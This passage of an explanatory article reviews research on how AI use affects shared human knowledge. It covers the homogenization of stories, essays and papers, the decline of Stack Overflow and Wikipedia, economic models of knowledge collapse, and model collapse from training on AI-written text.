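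A deposit that arXiv refunded for accepted papers would be fairer. If the deposit were $50, and moderators rejected 5 percent of a careful author's papers and 60 percent of a careless author's, each submission would cost the careful author $2.50 on average and the careless one $30, so the deposit would work as a costly signal. Authors would still need to have the $50, and those with strange but correct ideas might lose it more often than others.

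Avasthi would rather use software to do more of the checking. Authors would attach their data, code and records of their AI use, and papers with a full record would go through quickly. Honest researchers produce most of this anyway, while anyone who had done no real research would have to invent it. But AI is getting better at producing data and code as well as prose. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools are easy enough to find but take a lot of work to test and deploy, and that they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

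## Writing that grows more alike

A cap on submissions can reduce the number of papers, but it doesn't affect how similar they are. Homogenization, the growing similarity between different people's work, is harder to notice than an invented reference because there may be nothing wrong with any single text. An editor may find that every story in a pile is better written than last year's but that fewer of the plots are new.

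### Better stories, fewer differences

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, to be able to request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or to be able to request up to five. Nearly nine in ten writers with access asked for at least one idea, but they could not paste it into their story. Another 600 people then rated about six stories each before learning which writers had help.

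Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, meaning how well they suited the audience and might work as a book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 percent. Before starting, each writer took a quick creativity test, which was to list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. Writers who did badly on the test gained the most from AI and caught up with those who did well, who gained almost nothing.

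The stories in the groups with AI were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the rest of its group was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with five. These differences are larger than they sound, because the scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5 percent closer to the AI's ideas, so the writers seem to have stayed near the ideas they were given.

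Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer whose AI-inspired stories get better ratings has a reason to keep using AI, but if all writers do so, readers have a narrower range of stories to choose from. The experiment measured the writers' gain but not how reading many similar stories affects readers, because each evaluator read only two stories on each topic and rated them one at a time. All the AI ideas on a topic also came from the same one-sentence prompt, which probably made them more alike than if writers had described what they wanted.

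### How to measure similarity

Later studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The simplest measure is word variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its length. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, or 0.8. Longer texts repeat more words, so researchers usually correct for length. But word variety describes a single text, and a hundred essays can each have a rich vocabulary and still make the same point.

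To compare texts with each other, researchers in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) used an average over pairs:

homogenization of essay *i* = average of sim(*i*, *j*) over all other essays *j* on the same topic

Here sim(*i*, *j*) is the similarity of two essays, and the average over all essays describes the whole group. One can calculate similarity by looking for shared sequences of words or by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), each arrow has length 5, so the cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 would mean the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. By this kind of measure,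 essays people wrote with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, were more alike than essays people wrote alone.

Some embeddings capture style instead of meaning, and the choice can change the answer completely. The developers of a measuring tool, *emb-diversity* (2026), compared essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. They measured distance, which is 1 minus the similarity:

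| Average distance between two essays | Written by people | Written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| In meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| In style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The writing lost three-quarters of its variety in style but showed no loss of variety in meaning, so a researcher who measured only one would reach a different conclusion from a researcher who measured only the other.

Findings on word variety seem to have changed over time. According to the survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), nearly all earlier studies found a less varied vocabulary in AI text than in human text, and only two found the reverse. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that the average AI text was two standard deviations above the average human text in vocabulary variety. The models have changed since the earlier studies, which may explain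 the reversal.

### Stories, news and research papers

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for homogenization outside the laboratory. They scored the complexity of about 318,000 stories on Reddit, 380,000 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,000 computer science abstracts from arXiv, and calculated how much the scores varied each month. High variation means some people write plainly and others elaborately. After ChatGPT's release, the variation fell in all three collections.

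The evidence that AI caused this is uneven. On arXiv, the spread was already narrowing before ChatGPT, and it narrowed nearly three times as fast afterward. On arXiv and Reddit, the share of texts that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later narrowing. But the Reddit analysis allowed for delays of up to 20 months in a series of only 83 months, which leaves little data for each effect it estimated. On Patch, the spread dropped sharply at ChatGPT's release, but the share of AI text did not predict the change, so something else may have caused it.

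In an experiment where cause and effect are clearer, the team also had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. The spread of complexity narrowed in most cases, by up to half, but widened when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

Polishing also removed clues about the writer. Programs that guess an author's politics from a text scored 0.66 on the original texts and 0.59 on the polished ones, while random guessing would score 0.49. Psychologists who study mental health through people's writing would lose some of these clues, but people who don't want strangers to guess their politics might welcome the change. The programs were trained on unpolished texts, so they might recover some accuracy if trained on polished ones.

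Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*. They analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from every meeting of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, vocabulary became 19 percent more varied, a larger change than between any earlier pair of three-year periods. Variation in sentence length within a paper hardly changed.

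These measures describe individual papers, so they don't show whether papers by different people became more alike. Kosch and colleagues tested that by measuring the share of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of 25 randomly chosen papers from the same year. The share averaged 0.39 percent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. This is weak evidence that AI made the papers more alike. The rise began with papers submitted in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and ended when AI use was probably at its highest. But the test detects only identical wording and would miss papers that make the same argument in different words.

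It is also easy to get wrong. In an early version, the phrases the 2020 papers shared most often came from the publisher's copyright notice.

CHI papers as a group changed in style between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. A program that looked only at small words such as "of," "across" and "while" could tell fairly reliably which period a paper came from. But a whole field can move toward a new style without its papers becoming more alike, just as everyone in a city can start dressing more formally and still wear different clothes.

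### Admissions essays with more words and fewer ideas

College admissions essays are a good test because applicants write them to stand out. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements from before and after ChatGPT's release, written by 372,793 applicants. The words became more varied, but the ideas became more alike, both within each essay and across applicants. In three controlled experiments, using AI had this effect.

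This could explain some of the conflicting results, because researchers who count words would find more variety in these essays, while those who compare ideas would find less. Even when readers considered many essays together, they judged the later ones more creative because the varied vocabulary impressed them. Doshi and Hauser's evaluators might therefore have missed the similarity even if they had read a hundred stories. If readers don't notice the loss, it is less clear who is harmed, although an admissions office that wants students with different experiences and ideas may choose worse without knowing it.

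Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university and found that surface features of the essays converged after 2023. The changes were largest among rejected applicants and those who qualified for a fee waiver because of financial need. Some of this convergence may be fair, since wealthier families have long paid coaches to improve their children's essays and a chatbot offers some of the same help for little or nothing. But signs of AI use were associated with a larger drop in the chance of admission for poorer applicants than for richer ones with similar grades and test scores.

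When writing grows more alike, it usually moves closer to some people's style than to others', so it affects people differently. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing toward Western styles, in both content and phrasing. They also saved the Americans more time than the Indians.

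*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found a similar but small shift in scientific papers. After ChatGPT's release, papers with signs of AI use moved closer to the English of American scientists than other papers in the same journal and year did. This probably benefits a scientist whose work reviewers used to reject for its English, but someone describing a festival to other people who celebrate it has less to gain from sounding American.

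### When AI ideas add variety

AI suggestions do not always make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), researchers asked people to think of unusual uses for an everyday object after seeing example ideas. When the examples included ideas from AI, participants' ideas became more varied, but on average no more or less creative.

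This result may differ from Doshi and Hauser's because people encountered the AI's ideas differently. Doshi and Hauser's writers requested a plot and built a story on it. In the other experiment, people saw AI ideas mixed with human ones, as they might while scrolling through a website, and then came up with their own. An outside idea can broaden a discussion in which people already have ideas, but it narrows the range when everyone starts from it.

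### Why the best idea can get worse

Variety matters most when someone can choose the best of many attempts. Suppose ten people each propose an idea and a publisher picks the best. If the ideas are independent and their quality follows a normal distribution, the best of the ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the average unaided idea.

Now suppose that AI raises the quality of every idea by 0.3 but makes the ideas correlated at 0.5. Half the variance in quality then comes from something all ten people share, such as the plot that the chatbot tends to suggest, and the other half comes from each person. The shared part raises or lowers all ten ideas together, so the publisher gains nothing from it by choosing among them. The personal part has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71, so the best of ten averages 0.71 × 1.54 = 1.09. Adding the gain of 0.3 gives 1.39, so the best idea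 is worse than the 1.54 expected without AI, even though the typical idea is better.

In general, if *m* is the average of the best of *n* independent ideas, *g* is the gain from AI and ρ is the correlation, then

average of the best idea with AI = *g* + √(1 − ρ) × *m*

The result depends on how many ideas there are to choose from:

| Number of ideas | Best one, independent | Best one, with AI |
|---|---|---|
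| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.07 |

With fewer than four ideas, AI improves even the best one. With ten ideas, AI would still improve the best one if the correlation were below about 0.35 or the gain above about 0.45. Better models may therefore remove the loss even if ideas remain just as similar.

No one has measured this correlation. The similarity scores in the experiments don't measure it, since two stories can share a plot and differ greatly in quality. The calculation also assumes that the publisher recognizes the best idea. For many kinds of writing, such as thank-you letters, nobody selects the best one, so only the average quality matters.

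In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found a related effect in a model of hiring. Two firms hire one after the other from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms share. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they make the same mistakes.

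A simplified version with invented figures shows the problem. Suppose that one applicant is outstanding and the others are ordinary. A human evaluator recognizes the outstanding one 50 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. If a firm doesn't recognize this person, it hires someone else, and chance decides which firm goes first. A firm's probability of hiring the outstanding applicant is then:

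| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 37.5 percent if both had kept their evaluators. Both evaluators miss that applicant 25 percent of the time, but the shared algorithm misses the applicant for both firms 30 percent of the time. If the algorithm were right more than 75 percent of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it.

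Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general assumptions. However accurate the human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm exists that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off together. Writers who ask the same model for ideas are in a similar position. Its suggestions may be better than what most of them would have thought of, but any good idea it never suggests is missing from everyone's list.

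### Whether people adapt

Writers who use AI may sound less alike when they have an incentive to be original. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), researchers rewarded some participants for originality. These participants' AI-assisted writing became more varied, largely because they used less of the AI's text. But it was still less varied than the work of people who wrote without AI, and its technical quality was slightly lower.

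Admissions officers already penalize AI-written essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a public policy master's program in the United States. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector identified as mainly AI-written, although the program prohibited it. Essays had improved since ChatGPT's release, but in 2023 and 2024 each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants.

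In a separate test, the program's admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought AI had written. AI use kept growing despite the penalty, perhaps because applicants did not know about it. Applicants can also avoid the penalty by disguising the chatbot's style while keeping its ideas.

Changes in vocabulary do not prove that writers are adapting either. The word "delve," which became known as a sign of AI writing, was about nine times as common in CHI papers in 2024 as in 2022, but by 2026 it had returned to its old level. Over the same period, "underscore," another typical AI word, became ten times as common and did not decline. Kosch and colleagues think newer models stopped producing some of the words people had learned to recognize.

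### Style, thought and older tools

Similar style may matter little if people keep their own ideas, and they mostly do when a language model only polishes their writing. When Sourati's team had language models rewrite people's texts, 87 percent of the results scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Doshi and Hauser's stories and the admissions essays suggest that this is less true when people ask a model for ideas. The difference resembles the one between grammar software and the Bid Writer in hiring.

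Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that AI may also narrow people's perspectives and ways of reasoning. Language models learn to predict likely words, which favors common phrasing, and people who rely on them may come to think alike. This is plausible, but essays alone can't establish it, because an applicant who submits a chatbot's idea may still have different ideas of their own.

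Another objection is that writing was becoming more uniform before AI. Style guides and spelling checkers also standardize prose, and few people regret standard spelling. In the CHI papers, use of the passive voice had been declining since the late 1980s, and the trend toward longer words began about two years before ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues therefore think AI accelerated an existing trend rather than starting one. The acceleration may be considerable, however. On a common 100-point scale of reading ease, CHI papers became 2.9 points harder to read between 1982 and 2020, and another 5 points harder between 2025 and 2026, although Kosch and colleagues treat the 2026 figures as provisional.

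Earlier tools such as spelling checkers made the surface of writing more uniform but left the subject, plot and argument to the writer. A chatbot can supply all of these, as well as the wording, to millions of people at once.

### Assistants designed for variety

If similarity comes from giving everyone the same starting point, developers can vary the starting point. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having AI generate 300 plots in the roles of ten different characters. Stories by people who received these plots were as varied as stories people wrote alone. The loss of variety in the original experiment may therefore have come more from the single prompt than from AI itself.

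Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had 247 people write a creative and an argumentative essay, either alone, with advice from one chatbot (ChatGPT or Claude), or with advice from both. When people used both, each chatbot had its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the logic. Essays improved by about the same amount with one chatbot as with two. The average similarity between the main points of different people's essays was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one chatbot and 0.737 with two.

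The increase with one assistant is small and only just statistically significant, and the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether the second model or the division of roles helped. Like most research on the subject, it tested a single arrangement, a limitation that *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out.

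A third approach is to make the assistant avoid common answers. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) presents a technique that steers a model away from phrases typical of AI answers, which reduced such phrases by 43 to 95 percent. Of the 16 people who tried it, 11 said they would use the strongest version for several tasks, but only three said the same of ordinary assistants.

Users may not always want variety, however, because most of its benefit goes to other people. A writer who picks a less obvious idea makes the whole collection slightly richer but takes the risk that the idea is worse. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused than people with one, and they found the help less useful. A company that designs its product around user ratings would probably choose the single assistant.

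## Public answers and common knowledge

An answer from a chatbot usually reaches only the person who asked. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions for free, and anyone who later has the same problem can find the answer with a search. The site has accumulated roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers since 2008. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets an answer within seconds and spares volunteers the work, but leaves nothing for the next person to find.

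The loss from fewer public answers depends on what people would have posted. If a chatbot answers one programmer's question well, it will probably do the same for the next, and nobody misses the public version. The loss is greater when the chatbot doesn't know the answer, perhaps because the software is new, and somebody works it out without telling anyone.

### The first six months after ChatGPT

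Activity on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT appeared. To account for this, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the site with four others that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers, since ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

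Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, people posted 15 percent fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow than expected from the comparison. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and reached about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average fall was 10 percent, and the estimate was less certain. The true effect may be larger, because some people in Russia and China got around restrictions on ChatGPT. But the estimates would also include the effect of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow in those months.

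Both new and experienced users posted less than expected. The shortfall was about 8 percent among first-time users, about 22 percent among people with up to 100 earlier posts, and about 15 percent among experts with more than 100. Readers' votes on new posts hardly changed, which suggests that the posts' average quality stayed the same.

The comparison stops in May 2023. After that, capable models became available in Russia and China, and chatbots improved at mathematics, so the four sites were no longer a fair standard.

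### Stack Overflow in 2026

The decline since then has been much larger. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's own database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number of questions per month fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. The counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the real fall is probably slightly steeper. The counts also don't measure how many people still read the archive.

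AI cannot explain the whole decline, because the number of questions peaked long before chatbots, as Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. Many programmers found the site unfriendly. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, cited by PPC Land, 49 percent met obstacles such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. There may also have been less left to ask as the archive grew. But the number of questions per year fell by 39 percent in the six years to 2022 and by 92 percent in the next three. Neither the moderators nor the archive changed suddenly in 2022, so AI is the most likely cause of most of the later fall. The site's older problems may have made programmers quicker to leave.

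In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty to see which disappeared first. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. The basic questions that disappeared were mostly about popular topics, where language models had the most text to learn from.

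The number of advanced questions seems to have fallen even though their share has grown. If the Python shares held for the whole site, programmers posted about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025. Chatbots may now answer many of the questions that are no longer posted, but programmers have stopped publicly discussing most of the problems that need an expert.

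### Fewer readers on Wikipedia

People viewed Wikipedia's pages about 8 percent less between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, discovered the drop only after it improved its detection of bots, programs that visit pages automatically. The foundation said it made the change after a surge of apparently human visits, mostly from Brazil, as quoted in FlowingData (2025). Any such figure depends on telling people from bots, and Pew Research Center puts bot views in 2025 at more than 88 billion.

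The Wikimedia Foundation blames AI and social media for the fall in Wikipedia's page views. Christophe Henner, who used to chair its board, thinks AI has only sped up an older change. In his essay, *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), he notes that yearly page views fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83 percent. He argues that younger people scroll through short pieces on their phones and seldom read articles.

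In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, short AI-written answers above the search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German or French versions, whose readers mostly lived where Google did not yet show the summaries by default. Visits from search engines to the English versions fell by about 5 percent more than visits to the other versions, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Because only about 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, American readers' visits from search must have fallen by 12 to 14 percent if the summaries affected only them. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

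Such summaries don't hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that people commented more on Reddit after the summaries arrived, perhaps because Google's answers often link to it.

Wikipedia has fewer readers, but Henner says it has more articles than ever and that their quality has improved. He worries about who will maintain them. Many volunteers begin as readers who notice a mistake and correct it, and new registrations fell by 36 percent between 2016 and 2025. Most of that decline probably has little to do with AI, and Lyu and colleagues (2025) found only weak evidence that ChatGPT had reduced editing.

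### How common knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what could happen in the long run if people rely on AI advice. A doctor, for example, needs both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and personal knowledge about the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more when combined with the other. In the model, knowing the symptoms is worth nothing to a doctor who doesn't understand diseases.

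People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own program and also learns something that would help others. The engineer does this work for the fix. The contribution to general knowledge is too small to noticeably change the total, so nobody works harder for its sake.

General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and new software appear. If *X* measures how accurately people know the general facts, then

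1 / (next period's *X*) = 1 / (*X* + *c*) + *s*

where *c* is what people's learning adds in this period and *s* is how much the world changes before the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that *s* is 0.05 and *c* is 1. An *X* of 4 then stays at 4, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If people put in half the effort, so that *c* is 0.5, *X* gradually falls to about 2.9. With a tenth of the effort, it falls to about 1.4.

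If AI gives people accurate advice about their own cases, it replaces the part of learning they were rewarded for, so they make less effort and general knowledge declines. That decline makes understanding one's own case less valuable, so people make even less effort.

This feedback leads to what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, in which general knowledge eventually disappears, only if effort is very responsive to its reward. When *X* is already small, the effort needed to maintain it shrinks with its square, while the reward for effort shrinks with its square root. If *X* then falls to a quarter of its level, maintaining it takes a sixteenth of the effort, and the reward falls by half. If halving the reward cuts effort to less than a sixteenth, people do too little to maintain what remains. This happens when the elasticity of effort is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10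 percent smaller reward cuts effort by about a third.

Even then, collapse is not certain. If AI is below a certain accuracy, a society keeps much of its general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point and loses all of it if it starts below. Above that accuracy, every society in the model ends in collapse. If the elasticity is below 4, there is no tipping point, and general knowledge shrinks as AI improves but disappears only in the limit of perfect advice.

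### Why better advice can leave people worse off

More accurate advice helps each person at the time, and nobody in the model would gain by refusing it. This makes it a social dilemma, because the loss comes from everyone's reduced effort. An example with invented figures shows how the loss can outweigh the gain. Suppose a decision succeeds only if a person gets both the general facts and their own case right:

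| Advice from AI | Right about general facts | Right about own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Accurate | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Very accurate | 60% | 99% | 59% |

The first improvement in AI brings a benefit larger than the loss from reduced general knowledge. The second adds little because the advice was already good, and the loss is larger. The table leaves out the effort people save, and including it would make AI look somewhat better. Acemoglu and colleagues include it and still find that welfare rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls.

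### A moratorium and a cap

If AI advice can be too accurate, a regulator could help by making it less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-stage policy for a society with a tipping point. The regulator first imposes a moratorium on AI advice, so that people learn for themselves until general knowledge has recovered. It then allows the advice again but caps its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. A society that still has enough general knowledge can skip the moratorium, and it needs no cap if its AI's accuracy is below that level.

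The analysis ranks policies by average welfare over an endless future. A moratorium of any finite length therefore does not lower that average, however many bad decisions people make while it lasts. A government deciding whether to withhold good medical advice from current patients could not ignore the harm to them.

No developer has a reason to make its own product less accurate. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add that a country with a lead in AI has little interest in an international limit. Kallel and El Louadi prefer the model's other remedy, which is to pool what people learn more effectively, for example through public forums. Pooling always raises welfare in the model, but the protection it gives grows slowly with the size of the community. In a large community, each doubling in size raises the accuracy at which collapse begins by the same amount.

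Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the economy works against pooling knowledge, because companies can sell a private prediction more easily than a contribution to shared knowledge. He would have public institutions reward people for checking claims. He also believes Britain had already lost knowledge in its skilled trades for other reasons, so this kind of decline can happen without AI.

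### Which steps have evidence

On social media, according to Kallel and El Louadi, people summarized the model as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. But it is a theory whose main figures nobody has estimated:

| Step in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People share less in public when AI can help them | Measured on Stack Overflow, for six months |
| People learn less when AI helps them | Some, such as the fall in Chinese students' exam scores after they took up AI |
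| Effort is responsive enough for a tipping point | Not measured |
| General knowledge shrinks | Not measured |
| People then make worse decisions | Not measured |

Even the first step is less certain than it looks, because programmers may still explain their solutions to each other in private chats and company documents, which outsiders cannot count. In that case, some of the knowledge still exists but is no longer public.

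Kallel and El Louadi consider the elasticity the most important unknown. It probably varies between occupations, since doctors and lawyers must keep learning to hold a license and avoid lawsuits, while someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work doesn't have to. They suggest measuring how much people contribute in public as different companies adopt AI assistants at different times. If people spent the time they saved on harder problems and shared the results, the central mechanism would fail.

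They also propose checking whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. This test fits their summary better than it fits the original model, which holds the accuracy of the advice fixed. In that model, the advice remains good after the collapse, but people no longer know enough to use it.

Their historical argument is weaker. They recommend some skepticism about each new alarm because Socrates feared that writing would ruin memory, and people had similar fears about printing and the internet. But they concede that earlier tools stored and spread knowledge, while AI can also replace reasoning.

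In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the model are all alike and live for a single period, whereas in real societies generations overlap. Robbins compares older experts to the grandmothers whom anthropologists credit with helping children survive. These experts teach because others depend on them or because they value their reputation, so AI advice does not remove their motive. If even a few people keep contributing whatever the reward, general knowledge cannot fall to zero.

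This is correct in the model, but a small contribution protects only a small amount. In the numerical example, experts who kept *c* at 0.1 would leave *X* at 1.4 instead of 4. The evidence on whether experts keep contributing is mixed. Wikipedia edits rose by 37 percent between 2016 and 2025 although fewer newcomers joined, so experienced volunteers seem to be doing more. On Stack Overflow, experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions after ChatGPT appeared. The economists who measured this suggest that a smaller audience gave them less recognition. Experts also can't contribute answers unless people ask them questions.

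### When AI adds to common knowledge

The main version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That was untrue of mathematics in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. One AI model helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, for three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that people can verify the result extremely quickly.

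Acemoglu and colleagues make an exception for fields where a machine can check the result, such as games, the search for algorithms and formal proofs. They expect AI to create new knowledge there. In an extension of the model, AI adds a steady amount to general knowledge, which then never falls to zero. If AI alone added 1 per period in the numerical example, *X* would stay at 4 even if people stopped learning.

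They still conclude that more accurate personal advice reduces general knowledge, but they hold AI's own contribution to that knowledge fixed while its advice improves. In 2026, both AI's contribution and its advice improved. Kallel and El Louadi use a similar equation to show that general knowledge can grow if AI adds more than people stop contributing. They also cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are open to all biologists. No one has measured which effect is larger across a whole economy.

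Mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields. Doctors may need years to find out whether advice was good, so new knowledge is harder to tell from a plausible mistake in medicine than in mathematics. Mathematicians also publish their results because they get credit for them. A programmer can run the code and see at once whether a fix works, but has little reason to tell anyone. AI could help here too, by turning a private fix into a public explanation with almost no effort from the programmer.

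### One chatbot for every topic

Common knowledge can suffer even if people go on learning as much as before. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study people who each begin with some information and then adjust their beliefs to those of their contacts. An AI system learns from everyone's current beliefs and passes a summary back:

a person's next belief = (1 − β) × average belief of their contacts + β × the AI's answer

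the AI's next answer = ρ × its last answer + (1 − ρ) × average of people's current beliefs

β is how much the person relies on AI, and a low ρ means developers update the AI quickly. Both averages can give some people more weight than others. Beliefs eventually converge, and the test is how close they come to the unweighted average of what everyone knew at the start.

When a large group and a small one each talk mostly among themselves, the large group's beliefs may already have more influence than its size justifies. A quickly updated AI learns this distortion and repeats it to everyone, and their beliefs become its next training data. Developers could give the small group more weight, but the right amount depends on how separate the groups are and who uses the AI, which developers know only roughly. If updates are slow enough, some choices of weights give better results than having no AI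 across the whole range of plausible cases, but essentially none do if updates are too fast. The problem is related to model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on text from earlier models loses variety and accuracy.

The alternative is several sources that each learn from people who know a particular topic, such as local newspapers or community websites. Stack Overflow roughly fits this description. In this model, having such specialized sources is always better than having none, and replacing them with a single AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. The single AI could still be better on all the others. The paper contains no data on how often either happens.

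AI companies pay for some specialized sources. Companies buy fast, reliable access to Wikipedia's articles through Wikimedia Enterprise, though the articles remain free for everyone. Henner wants to add paid services for checking facts. OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content. Such payments can keep a site running, but they don't give programmers a reason to post questions there. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by 73 percent in the year after the agreement.

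## AI trained on AI-written text

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, and earlier models write a growing share of that text. A blogger who posts a chatbot's article saves an afternoon and adds one page to the billions already online. If enough people do the same, the next models may lose variety and accuracy and give worse help to everyone who uses them. Researchers have produced this effect, called model collapse, many times in experiments, but the evidence from 2026 gives little sign of it in the models people use.

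### Copies of copies

The best-known demonstration is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate the same amount of text, trained the next model on that text alone, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

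Rare content disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain dialect, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the dialect is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 percent. If none does, a model trained only on the new texts cannot learn that the dialect exists. Common content survives much longer. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, in a simple model of word frequencies, the number of generations before a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* explains that a collapsing model's answers would drift further and further from the original data, rather than simply stopping.

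### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

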